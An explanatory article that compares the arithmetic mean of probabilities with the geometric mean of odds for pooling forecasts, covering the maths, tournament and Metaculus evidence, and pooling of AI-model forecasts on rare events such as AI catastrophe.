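# Geometric mean of odds or arithmetic mean of probabilities: how to average forecasts, and what it does to estimates of AI catastrophe

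## What are the two averages, and when do they disagree?

Forecast pooling, or forecast aggregation, combines several people's probabilities for an event into a single probability. Forecasting platforms and survey researchers do it routinely because forecasters rarely agree and readers usually want one number. The formula used to combine the forecasts is called a pooling rule. The two most common rules are the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which adds the forecasts and divides by their number, and the geometric mean of the odds, which converts the n forecasts to odds, multiplies them, and takes the nth root.

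The two averages are nearly the same on most everyday questions, but they can differ by a large factor on improbable events. For example, when people forecast the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), one average of their answers can be several times the other, and in some cases more than twenty times. People who study forecasting still disagree about which average to use.

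### Probability, odds and log odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p). An event with a probability of 10% has odds of 0.1/0.9, which is 1 to 9, or about 0.111. (Bookmakers quote the odds against an event, so they would call this 9 to 1.) At 50% the odds are 1, and at 99% they are 99. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1+o).

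The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, so 10% becomes −2.20 and 90% becomes +2.20. This scale stretches both ends of the probability range, which explains nearly all the differences between the two averages. Going from 50% to 51% changes the log odds by 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% changes them by 0.70. Going from 1% down to 0.1% changes them as much as going from 10% up to about 53%.

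### The pooling rules

For n forecasts p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the arithmetic mean is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. Convert each forecast to odds, multiply the n odds together and take the n-th root, then turn the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), pooled probability = O / (1 + O).

Averaging the log odds and converting back to a probability gives the same number as the geometric mean of odds. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the rule that way in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a study of pooled forecasts by language models. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses the common technical names, which are linear pooling for the arithmetic mean of probabilities and logarithmic pooling for the geometric mean of odds. Both rules also have weighted versions, in which some forecasters count for more than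 others, but the examples below weight everyone equally.

If one forecaster gives a probability of 10% and another gives 1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. To find the geometric mean of the odds, we convert the probabilities to odds of 0.1111 and 0.0101, multiply them to get 0.001122, and take the square root, which is 0.0335. Converting back to a probability gives 0.0335/1.0335, or 3.2%.

The geometric mean of odds can be higher or lower than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, for which the arithmetic mean is 0.55 and the geometric mean is 0.57. Unless all the forecasts are identical, the geometric mean is higher when they are all above 50% and lower when they are all below 50%, as with forecasts of rare events.

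If a third forecaster gives 0.1%, the arithmetic mean of 10%, 1% and 0.1% is 3.7%. The product of the three odds is about 0.00000112, and its cube root is 0.0104, which gives a pooled probability of about 1.0%. The arithmetic mean is now 3.6 times the pooled probability, up from 1.7 times with two forecasters.

The usual third choice is the median, which is the middle forecast when they are sorted by size, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number. The forecasting platform Metaculus bases its community prediction on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The median depends on how many forecasts lie on each side of the middle, not on how far away they are. The table shows how the result of each rule changes when one forecaster in the group of three changes their forecast.

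| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 10%, 1%, 0.1% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10%, 1%, 0.0001% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 40%, 1%, 0.1% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 1% |

In the third row, the lowest forecaster's probability is a thousand times lower. The arithmetic mean does not change at the precision shown, but the geometric mean falls tenfold. In the last row, the highest forecaster moves from 10% to 40%, which nearly quadruples the arithmetic mean and almost doubles the geometric mean. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that logarithmic pooling gives real weight to an expert's low probability, while linear pooling does not. Whether the forecast of 0.0001% deserves that weight depends on whether the expert knows something the others don't or is just overconfident.

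A forecast of exactly zero is an extreme case of this sensitivity. Its odds are zero, so the product is zero, and one forecaster can override the rest of the group. If another forecaster answers 100%, the formula is undefined. For such cases, Peng and colleagues by convention return 0 if someone answered 0 and nobody answered 1, 1 if someone answered 1 and nobody answered 0, and 0.5 if both answers occur.

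### Why not simply take the geometric mean of the probabilities?

The geometric mean is taken over odds because taking it over probabilities gives contradictory answers. The geometric mean of 10% and 1% is the square root of 0.001, or 3.2%. But the same two forecasters also gave the event a 90% and a 99% chance of not happening, and the geometric mean of those is 94.4%. The two results add up to 97.6% instead of 100%, so the event's chance comes out as 3.2% if the question is whether it will happen, and 5.6% if the question is whether it won't.

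Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling* that the plain geometric mean does not always produce a probability function, so the results have to be rescaled to sum to 1. Pettigrew's *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) includes this step in the definition. Here, rescaling divides 0.0316 by 0.9756 and gives 3.24%, the same probability that the geometric mean of the odds gives. For a yes-or-no question, the rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds are the same rule.

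Because of the rescaling, the geometric pool's probability for an outcome can depend on how one divides the alternatives, as Pettigrew and Weisberg also note. Suppose "no catastrophe" splits into two outcomes, A and B. The first forecaster gives 10% to catastrophe, 80% to A and 10% to B; the second gives 1%, 10% and 89%. Pooling over all three outcomes puts catastrophe at 5.2%, while the yes-or-no version gives 3.2%, even though each forecaster's probability of catastrophe is the same in both cases. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% however one divides the alternatives. Most of the forecasts that people pool in practice answer yes-or-no questions, so the problem seldom arises.

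### When the choice hardly matters

In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019), Luisa Rodriguez estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war from four rough sources. One wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years suggested about 1.40% a year. In a 2005 survey of experts by Senator Richard Lugar, the median chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%, or 2.21% a year. A 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks implied a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people. The fourth figure, 0.40%, came from superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Rodriguez took the simple average, 1.1%, and noted in a footnote that formal Bayesian updating would have been better but time was short.

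The geometric mean of the odds for the same four numbers is 0.84%, which is lower by about a quarter of a percentage point, or a factor of 1.3. That difference is too small to matter given how crude the inputs are (one of them rests on a single event in 1945). The two averages move apart as the spread between forecasts grows, and although these four estimates are all small, the largest is less than six times the smallest.

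Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who favours the geometric mean of odds, measured the effect of spread by simulation. Sevilla drew 100,000 sets of ten forecasts, with log odds that followed a bell curve, and pooled each set both ways. When the middle 90% of individual forecasts ran from 10% to 90%, the two pooled figures typically differed by 0 to 3 percentage points. When the forecasts ran from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference typically fell between 0 and 18 points. (These ranges leave out the most extreme 5% of cases at each end, so 18 points is not a ceiling.)

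Percentage points are a sensible unit for comparing probabilities near 50%, where both of Sevilla's ranges are centred, but a poor one for rare events. The pooled figures of 3.7% and 1.0% in the earlier example are only 2.7 points apart, which would be a small difference in Sevilla's first range, yet one is more than three times the other. The ratio matters more to a reader estimating expected deaths or financial losses, because those estimates are proportional to the probability.

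### Why the ratio grows when probabilities are small

The arithmetic mean of n forecasts is always at least the largest forecast divided by n, because no forecast can be negative. If one person out of ten says 20%, the mean cannot fall below 2%, whatever the other nine say. If the other nine all say 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is 2.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.022%, about ninety times lower.

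The geometric mean has no such floor, because it responds to ratios. Dividing one of ten small forecasts by a thousand roughly halves the pooled figure, and dividing all ten by a thousand lowers it by a factor of a thousand. The ratios between forecasts can also be much larger when the probabilities are small. Two forecasts between 10% and 90% differ by at most a factor of nine in probability, while two forecasts below 1% can differ by a factor of a million even though both forecasters think the event very unlikely.

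A standard result about the log-normal distribution puts a number on this. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. For very small probabilities the odds and the probability are almost equal (1% has odds of 1.01%), so the geometric mean of odds is close to the plain geometric mean of the forecasts. Let the natural logarithms of the forecasts have mean m and standard deviation s. The geometric mean is exp(m), which is also the median. The arithmetic mean is exp(m + s²/2), because the forecasts above the middle add more to a sum than the forecasts below it take away. Dividing one by the other leaves

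arithmetic mean / geometric mean ≈ exp(s²/2).

The ratio grows exponentially with the square of the spread. If one standard deviation is a factor of three, s is 1.10 and the ratio is 1.8. If it is a factor of five, the ratio is 3.7, and if it is a factor of ten, s is 2.30 and the ratio is about 14. Rodriguez's four estimates have an s of 0.77, for which the formula gives 1.35, close to the actual 1.3.

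The figure of 14 assumes a large crowd and forecasts so small that the ceiling of 100% has no effect. With the same spread in the odds, the ratio is nearer 10 if the median forecast is 0.1%, and nearer 6 if it is 1%. Crowd size matters because, in a log-normal crowd with a spread of one order of magnitude, the highest 1% or so of forecasters supply half of the arithmetic mean. A group of five or ten people will usually contain nobody from that top 1%, so its two averages will be closer together than the formula suggests. If the group does include such a person, the arithmetic mean jumps. When opinions are this far apart, the arithmetic mean of a small panel therefore depends heavily on chance. The geometric mean is much less sensitive to a single high answer, though a single very low answer can still drag it down.

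### Scores, calibration and extremizing

People compare the two rules using a few measures of forecasting quality. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

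The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is averaged over questions, and lower is better. The same 10% forecast scores 0.105 if the event does not happen and 2.30 if it does. The two scores treat confident errors very differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.980, and after a forecast of 0.1% it is only slightly worse, at 0.998. The log score rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and it has no upper limit.

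Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of an improper score that awards forecasters the probability they put on the correct answer. This rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes 80% would expect a score of 0.68 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from reporting 100%.

In the first example, the arithmetic mean of 5.5% scores better than the geometric mean of 3.2% if the event happens. If it doesn't, the geometric mean scores better, but by a much smaller margin. Over many questions with those same two forecasts, the geometric mean does better on either score if fewer than about 4.3% of the events happen, and the arithmetic mean does better if more than about 4.4% do. We can't work out by algebra which average will do better, because that depends on the forecasters and the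 questions.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy occur, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. If eighty-five occur, the forecasts were underconfident, meaning too close to 50%. Calibration alone does not make someone a good forecaster. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

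Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar point out in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that averages of calibrated forecasts, whether of probabilities or of log odds, tend to be underconfident. The common remedy is extremizing, which means moving the pooled forecast further from a reference point, usually 50%, by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1.

An example from Satopää and colleagues shows why that might be right. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each should now give a probability of 2/3 (odds of 2) that the coin is two-headed, so both averages are also 2/3. If the forecasters saw different flips, their combined evidence supports odds of 4, or a probability of 4/5, which is the result of multiplying the average log odds by 2. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is already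 correct and extremizing would be a mistake. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which factor to use.

The extremizing factor has a large effect on small probabilities. A modest factor of 1.5 lowers the pooled 3.2% from the first example to 0.6%.

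## What did the Good Judgment Project and other studies find?

Researchers have compared the two averages by scoring them on questions whose answers are now known. With human forecasters, averaging log odds has usually done a little better than averaging probabilities. The difference in Brier score ranges from a few thousandths of a point to perhaps two hundredths, and it is small among the most skilled forecasters. With AI forecasters, neither average is consistently better. Very little of this evidence involves forecasts below 1%, where the two averages can differ most.

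### The forecasting tournament

Most of the evidence from human forecasters comes from a four-year tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Teams of researchers competed to forecast world events, and IARPA set 100 to 150 questions a year. One question, posed on 1 September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months (it did not). The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of people to make forecasts. These forecasters knew they would be judged by their Brier scores, and they could revise a forecast for as long as the question stayed open.

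Some participants answered exactly 0% or 100%. Researchers who average log odds have to replace those answers with less extreme values, and the choice of replacement affects the result. If nine people say 10% and one says 0%, the geometric mean of odds is 8.0% if the 0% is replaced with 1%, and 6.5% if it is replaced with 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 9% either way.

### The 2014 comparison

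*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports an early test of pooling rules on tournament forecasts, made by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The researchers derived their rule from a model of how experts arrive at a probability. It averages the log odds and extremizes the result by a single factor, which they fitted to the data. This rule beat several widely used alternatives.

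According to the blog post *Aggregating forecasts*, the rules that performed worse included the arithmetic mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and a "beta-transformed" linear pool, which averages the probabilities and then adjusts the result with a fitted curve. The post also notes that the real forecasts did not fit the statistical assumptions of the model used to derive the winning rule. The rule still performed best, which suggests that its success does not depend on those assumptions being right.

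An extremized version of the geometric mean of odds scored best and the plain version scored lower, though people sometimes cite this result as a victory for the geometric mean of odds in general. A secondary finding is more relevant to the choice between the two plain averages. The geometric mean of odds without any extra factor scored better than the arithmetic mean and the median, although some of the more complex rules beat it.

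Although the test had 1,300 forecasters, the sample for comparing pooling rules is 69 questions, because each rule produces only one pooled forecast per question, and each question has one outcome. In a sample that small, a few surprising outcomes can change which rule scores better, especially when one rule usually gives lower probabilities to unlikely events than the other.

### Superforecasters in the second year

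The tournament's second year allows a comparison with exact scores. Forty-four superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in the first year, answered questions about 123 events, of which 23 happened. Each question drew 17 to 34 forecasts, with an average of 24. Forecasts of 0% and 100% counted as 0.1% and 99.9%.

The arithmetic mean of these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.132, and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.128. A forecaster who knew only that 23 of the 123 events would happen, and so gave each of the 123 a 19% chance, would score 0.152. The arithmetic mean improved on that score by 0.020 and the geometric mean of odds by 0.024, which is about a fifth more.

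The Brier score splits into parts. One part penalizes poor calibration, and the two rules were almost level on it, at 0.026 for the arithmetic mean and 0.025 for the geometric mean. Another part, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happened from those that did not, with higher scores being better. The geometric mean scored 0.048 and the arithmetic mean 0.045. Most of the geometric mean's lead therefore came from better resolution, though gaps of a few thousandths are weak evidence.

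The geometric mean's overall lead was small, averaging 0.004 per question, or about 0.5 in total over 123 questions. If an event happens after the arithmetic mean gave it 30% and the geometric mean gave it 20%, the arithmetic mean's penalty is 0.49 and the geometric mean's is 0.64, a difference of 0.15. Three or four more upsets like that would have erased the geometric mean's lead for the year.

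### Where the gains come from

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used all four years of tournament data to examine why some rules scored better than others. They split each rule's improvement over a typical individual forecaster into less bias, less noise and better use of information.

In their model, a quantity Z* adds up everything that bears on an event, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Forecaster k sees only a sample of the relevant signals, mixed with irrelevant ones, and these add up to Z_k. Both quantities follow a bell curve. The three components are then

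bias = mean of Z_k − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z_k and Z*

noise = variance of Z_k − covariance of Z_k and Z*.

The forecaster does not know about their own bias and noise, and reports the probability

p_k = Φ(Z_k / √(1 − information)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More information pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% and keeps them calibrated. Bias moves all of them up or down. Noise adds variation that has nothing to do with the outcome, and it can leave a forecaster overconfident or underconfident. To analyse a pooling rule, Satopää and colleagues treat its output as if it came from one more forecaster and estimate the same three components for it.

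The yes-or-no questions stayed open for at most 180 days and were worded so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Some participants worked alone, and others worked in teams that could discuss their forecasts. Half of the solo conditions and half of the team conditions included training in probabilistic reasoning. The top 2% of forecasters from each year, called superforecasters, formed a separate group.

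They tested the probit average alongside the arithmetic mean, which they call the probability average. The probit average converts each probability with the inverse of Φ, averages the results, and converts back with Φ. This is similar to averaging log odds but stretches the scale differently. For forecasts of 10% and 1%, it gives 3.6%, close to the 3.2% from the geometric mean of odds and well below the arithmetic mean of 5.5%.

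Thirty days before a question resolved, taking the arithmetic mean of untrained individuals' probabilities reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. It also increased bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. This offset more than a quarter of the improvement and left a net gain of about 0.05. The probit average also reduced noise, but it left bias and information at roughly the same levels as for the individuals.

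The extra bias arises because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. When a well-informed person would say 5%, a forecast can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Suppose two forecasters get the odds wrong by a factor of four in opposite directions, so one says 17.4% and the other 1.3%. The arithmetic mean is 9.3%, nearly twice the right answer, while the geometric mean of odds is 5%. This example favours the geometric mean by design, because the errors are symmetrical in log odds. Real errors in the tournament seem to have been close enough to this pattern for the probit average to remove nearly all of the added bias.

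Satopää and colleagues drew random crowds of 5 to 75 people, 250 of each size, and found that adding people reduced noise a little further but left the bias towards 50% in place. Discarding the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging removed most of that bias. But nobody has a principled way to decide in advance how many to discard, which is one reason the researchers recommend the probit average as a simple alternative.

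The composition of the crowd mattered more. Another test used groups of ten, ranging from ten members of the same team to ten people who had never compared notes. The more strangers a group contained, the further the arithmetic mean fell behind the probit average, because people who work alone give more varied forecasts. The arithmetic mean added bias mainly to long-range forecasts, and it lost information mostly in the last days before an event, when some forecasters had seen the relevant news and others had not.

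Among superforecasters, the differences between the rules were small and not statistically significant, which is consistent with the gap of only 0.004 in the second year. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters' remaining disagreements are mostly noise, which any reasonable average reduces.

These results support averaging ordinary geopolitical forecasts on a scale that stretches probabilities near 0% and 100%, but they are much weaker evidence about how to average forecasts of one in ten and one in a million. The probit average resembles the geometric mean of odds less and less as forecasts approach zero. For forecasts of 10%, 1% and 0.0001%, the probit average is 0.27%, while the geometric mean of odds is 0.10%. The analysis also counted answers of 0% as 1%, which made the answers that would have tested the difference less extreme.

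In its second year, the project also ran prediction markets, where participants traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. The markets improved on individual accuracy more than any of the averages did, because trading combined information that the averages left scattered among forecasters.

### Tests in which the averages nearly tie

An older experiment, David Seaver's *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978), found almost no difference in performance between the arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds. Eleven groups of four people gave probabilities for 100 general-knowledge questions. Individual answers stayed between 5% and 95%, which largely explains the similar results.

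If four people forecast 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, which cover much of the lower half of that range, the arithmetic mean is 18.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 15.0%. The expected Brier penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the true probability, so even if 15.0% were exactly right, the arithmetic mean would do only 0.0014 worse per question. If all 100 questions looked like this, chance in the outcomes would typically shift the average difference by about 0.003 in either direction, enough to hide the geometric mean's advantage. Seaver's result is therefore compatible with a small advantage for either rule.

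Discussion between forecasters also narrows the gap. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many pooling rules on three datasets, with the arithmetic mean, the median and averages of transformed estimates as benchmarks. Two datasets came from IARPA research. In the third, participants judged whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other scientists repeated the study.

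For two of the three datasets, participants gave a first estimate, saw the rest of the group's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and then answered again. Hanea and colleagues normally pooled the second answers. People who have just read each other's reasons tend to disagree less, which brings the two averages closer together. Most of the rules were very close in accuracy and calibration, though a majority beat the simple average and the median. Many of those rules were weighted arithmetic means that gave more weight to people who showed signs of good judgment, such as a willingness to change their minds. The overall result therefore supports weighting forecasters more than it supports averaging on a different scale.

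In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used the broadest collection of human data, with 14 datasets. They compared the arithmetic mean with a rule they call Logit and two more elaborate methods, scoring them with both the Brier score and the log score. Each method had strong results on some datasets, but none performed consistently well across all 14.

Readers could easily take this as a test of the two plain averages, but Logit is extremized: it doubles the average log odds. For forecasts of 10% and 1%, that lowers the pooled figure from 3.2% to 0.11%. A dataset on which Logit loses to the arithmetic mean might still favour the geometric mean, because the doubling could be what did the damage. The reverse holds as well: some of Logit's wins may come from the doubling. (Their Brier scores are also twice as large as those quoted elsewhere, because their formula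 multiplies the squared error by two.)

Wang and colleagues got more consistent gains by changing whose forecasts they averaged. They rated forecasters by comparing their answers with everyone else's, without using outcomes. For each question they kept the top-rated tenth of forecasters, or the top ten people if that was more, and then applied either the arithmetic mean or Logit. This improved accuracy across the datasets with each of the five rating methods they used.

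### The tournament is not Good Judgment Open

The Good Judgment results described here come from the IARPA tournament, not from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The tournament team randomly assigned many participants to work alone or in teams, and it paid people for taking part. Such arrangements can change how far apart the two averages lie, as the effect of teamwork shows, so the size of one average's lead over the other in the tournament may not carry over to a public website.

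*Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) tests a more recent pooling method on 650 questions from Metaculus, rather than on data from the website. The method estimates when the crowd's opinion last shifted, perhaps because of news, and gives more weight to forecasts made since then. It pools the forecasts with a weighted median, so its success is not direct evidence for either mean. A separate comparison on Metaculus questions also found that the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean.

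### Pooling the forecasts of AI models

Language models now produce many forecasts, so researchers can test pooling rules on far more questions than human volunteers would answer. Much of this work uses ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions about future events from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and datasets, and scores the models once the answers are known.

*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, includes a small comparison of ways to pool forecasts from three leading models. The geometric mean of odds and the geometric mean of the raw probabilities both had a Brier score of 0.194. The median and a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme forecasts before averaging, both scored 0.197. The trimmed mean is the closest of these to a plain arithmetic mean. The gap of 0.003 is about as large as the gap among superforecasters, and each score has a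 margin of error of about 0.024. The uncertainty about the difference is probably smaller than that margin because every rule was tested on the same questions, but the result is still weak evidence for either side.

Forecasters can also run one AI system several times on the same question and average its answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares the two averages and finds that averaging log odds does not consistently do better than averaging probabilities. Repeated runs differ largely by chance, so there is less scattered knowledge to combine than in a crowd of people. Similarly, the choice of rule made little difference for the superforecasters.

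The paper gives a mathematical reason to prefer the arithmetic mean here. The Brier score is a convex function of the probability, meaning its graph curves upwards, so the score of the arithmetic mean is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. The same is true of the log score.

The geometric mean of odds has no such guarantee under the Brier score. Suppose forecasts of 50% and 1% precede an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.98, with an average of 0.62. The geometric mean of odds is 9.1%, which scores 0.83, worse than picking one of the two forecasts at random would score on average. The arithmetic mean is 25.5% and scores 0.56. Under the log score, the geometric mean of odds has the guarantee, because that score is also convex in the log odds. These guarantees don't determine which average will do better over many questions, since a rule without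 one can still do better in practice.

Averaging log odds helps when runs fail. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system in which a crashed run returns 50% by default. If four runs say 95% and a fifth crashes, the arithmetic mean drops by 9 percentage points, to 86%. The average of the log odds drops by only about 4 points, to 91%, because 50% has log odds of zero and counts as a weak opinion.

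The largest of these tests is by Peng and colleagues. They took forecasts that AI models made on ForecastBench between July 2024 and June 2026, and sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they identified the most accurate model and tested whether the pooled forecasts of two weaker models could match it. There were 1,121 such pairs.

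With equal weights, neither average was consistently better. Of the 1,121 pairs, the arithmetic mean matched or beat the best model in 70 (6.2%) and the geometric mean of odds in 52 (4.6%). The geometric mean more often came within 5% of the best model's Brier score, in 375 pairs against 345. The arithmetic mean more often beat both models in the pair, in 66% of pairs against 61%. The pairs share models and questions, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, and differences this small could easily be chance. Under either rule, 8 of the 16 groups had at least one pair that matched the best model.

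The gap was larger when Peng and colleagues gave each model a weight learned from past questions. Linear pooling, the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities, matched or beat the best model in 28% of pairs, while the weighted average of log odds did so in only 7%. Of all the results in these studies, this one most clearly favors averaging probabilities.

The learned weights did not have to add up to 1, which may explain part of the result. If two models both give 50% and have weights of 0.3 and 0.4, linear pooling gives 35%, so it can correct for models whose probabilities are generally too high. A weighted average of log odds gives 50% whatever the weights are, because the log odds of 50% are zero. Since only the linear rule could make this kind of correction, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the averaging scale. The correction probably does not explain the whole result,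 because Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating models one at a time could not generally account for the success of the weaker pairs.

The gap between the learned rules also narrowed with more models, at least when counted by group. With three models, some combination matched the best model in 12 of the 16 groups under linear pooling and in 11 under log odds pooling. With four or five models, the count was 11 under both rules.

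In a related experiment that Peng and colleagues summarize, Douven (2026) pooled the forecasts of fifteen language models. Pooling rules learned from past data, including a neural network, beat both the individual models and the classical averages. People who pool forecasts can therefore often do better than either plain mean if they have a long record of resolved questions to learn from, but no such record exists for a single unprecedented event.

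### The results compared

The table covers the studies that tested the two means, or close relatives of them, without learned weights.

| Study | Questions | Range of forecasts | Gap between the two means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satopää and colleagues, 2014 | 69 geopolitical questions | 0% to 100% allowed | Geometric mean of odds better |
| Superforecasters, second tournament year | 123 geopolitical questions | 0% and 100% counted as 0.1% and 99.9% | Geometric mean of odds better by 0.004 (0.128 against 0.132) |
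| Satopää and colleagues, four tournament years | Hundreds of geopolitical questions | 0% and 100% counted as 1% and 99% | Probit average better for untrained individuals, where the arithmetic mean lost about 0.02 to bias and missing information; no significant difference for superforecasters |
| Seaver, 1978 | 100 general-knowledge questions | 5% to 95% | About equal |
| *ForecastBench*, three AI models | Benchmark questions on future events | 0% to 100% allowed | Geometric mean of odds better than a trimmed mean by 0.003 (0.194 against 0.197) |
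| Peng and colleagues, pairs of AI models | More than 1,000 in each of 16 groups | 0% to 100% allowed | Mixed: arithmetic mean matched the best model more often (6.2% of pairs against 4.6%), geometric mean of odds came within 5% of it more often (33.5% against 30.8%) |

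## What did the comparisons on Metaculus find?

The geometric mean of odds has also scored better than the arithmetic mean on Metaculus, a public website where anyone can forecast. Across 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, its Brier score was better by 0.006 to 0.008, a little more than the 0.004 difference among the tournament's superforecasters. But giving newer forecasts more weight improved the scores about twice as much as switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean.

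### How Metaculus forms its community prediction

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Most of its questions concern science, technology, health or geopolitics. To answer a yes-or-no question, forecasters set a probability with a slider, and they can change it until the question closes. They earn scores for accuracy instead of trading as they would in a prediction market, and some tournaments pay prizes.

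For each question, Metaculus publishes a single figure called the community prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to

e^√n,

and the community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. On a question with 78 forecasters, the newest forecast gets about 6% of the weight, compared with 1.3% if everyone counted equally. The newest ten or eleven people hold half of the weight between them, and the oldest forecast counts for almost nothing. The aim is a figure that moves when opinion really shifts but doesn't react much to outliers.

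Metaculus used the same weights in 2021, but it now also removes old forecasts. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime (20 days for a question open for 200 days) unless the forecaster confirms or updates it. Metaculus announced changes to this feature in June 2025, almost four years after the test described below. If many old forecasts now lapse, recency weighting has less to correct than it did then.

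Forecasters can usually see the community prediction, and seeing it probably narrows the gap between the two averages, as discussion does. Metaculus hides the prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest answers don't influence everyone else's, and then shows it to anyone who hasn't chosen to hide it.

### The test on 847 questions

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to pool forecasts, relying mainly on the tournament study from 2014. A commentator writing as Simon M replied with a test on Metaculus's record and published the code.

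The script downloads every resolved question and keeps the yes-or-no questions with a clear outcome. For each one, Metaculus supplied two histograms of the forecasts, each with 99 bars from 1% to 99%. One counted everybody equally and the other used the recency weights. The script pools each histogram in five ways, gives every pooled forecast a Brier score and a log score, and averages the scores over the questions.

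Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. A tenth had fewer than about 34, and another tenth had more than about 188. Most of these crowds were larger than the groups of 17 to 34 superforecasters in the tournament's second year.

| Pooling rule | Brier score, recency-weighted | Log score, recency-weighted | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
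| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean on both scores, with or without recency weights. The arithmetic mean came last in every column.

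For comparison, 36% of a slightly larger set of Metaculus questions from the same year resolved yes, and a person who answered 36% every time would have a Brier score of 0.230. With recency weights, the arithmetic mean reduces this error by 47% and the geometric mean of odds reduces it by 50%.

A log score can be converted into the typical probability (a geometric average over the questions) that a method assigned to the correct answer. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.370, which corresponds to 69.1%. The arithmetic mean of probabilities scored 0.392, which corresponds to 67.6%, about one and a half percentage points lower.

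The extremized rule's ranking depended heavily on which score was used. The rule multiplies the log odds by 2.5, which turns a pooled forecast of 10% into 0.4%. With recency weights, it had the second-best Brier score in the table but the second-worst log score, which is harsher on confident mistakes. In a later test on 899 questions, Sevilla found that smaller factors did better.

### Recency weighting mattered more than the rule

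Giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy more than switching from the arithmetic mean of probabilities to the geometric mean of odds. Recency weighting improved the Brier score of the arithmetic mean by 0.016, from 0.138 to 0.122, that of the geometric mean by 0.014, and that of the median by 0.013. Switching to the geometric mean improved the Brier score by 0.008 with equal weights and 0.006 with recency weights. Log scores improved by 0.037 to 0.046 with recency weighting and by 0.022 to 0.029 with the switch.

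An arithmetic mean that gave newer forecasts more weight would have scored 0.122, compared with 0.130 for a geometric mean of odds that counted everyone equally.

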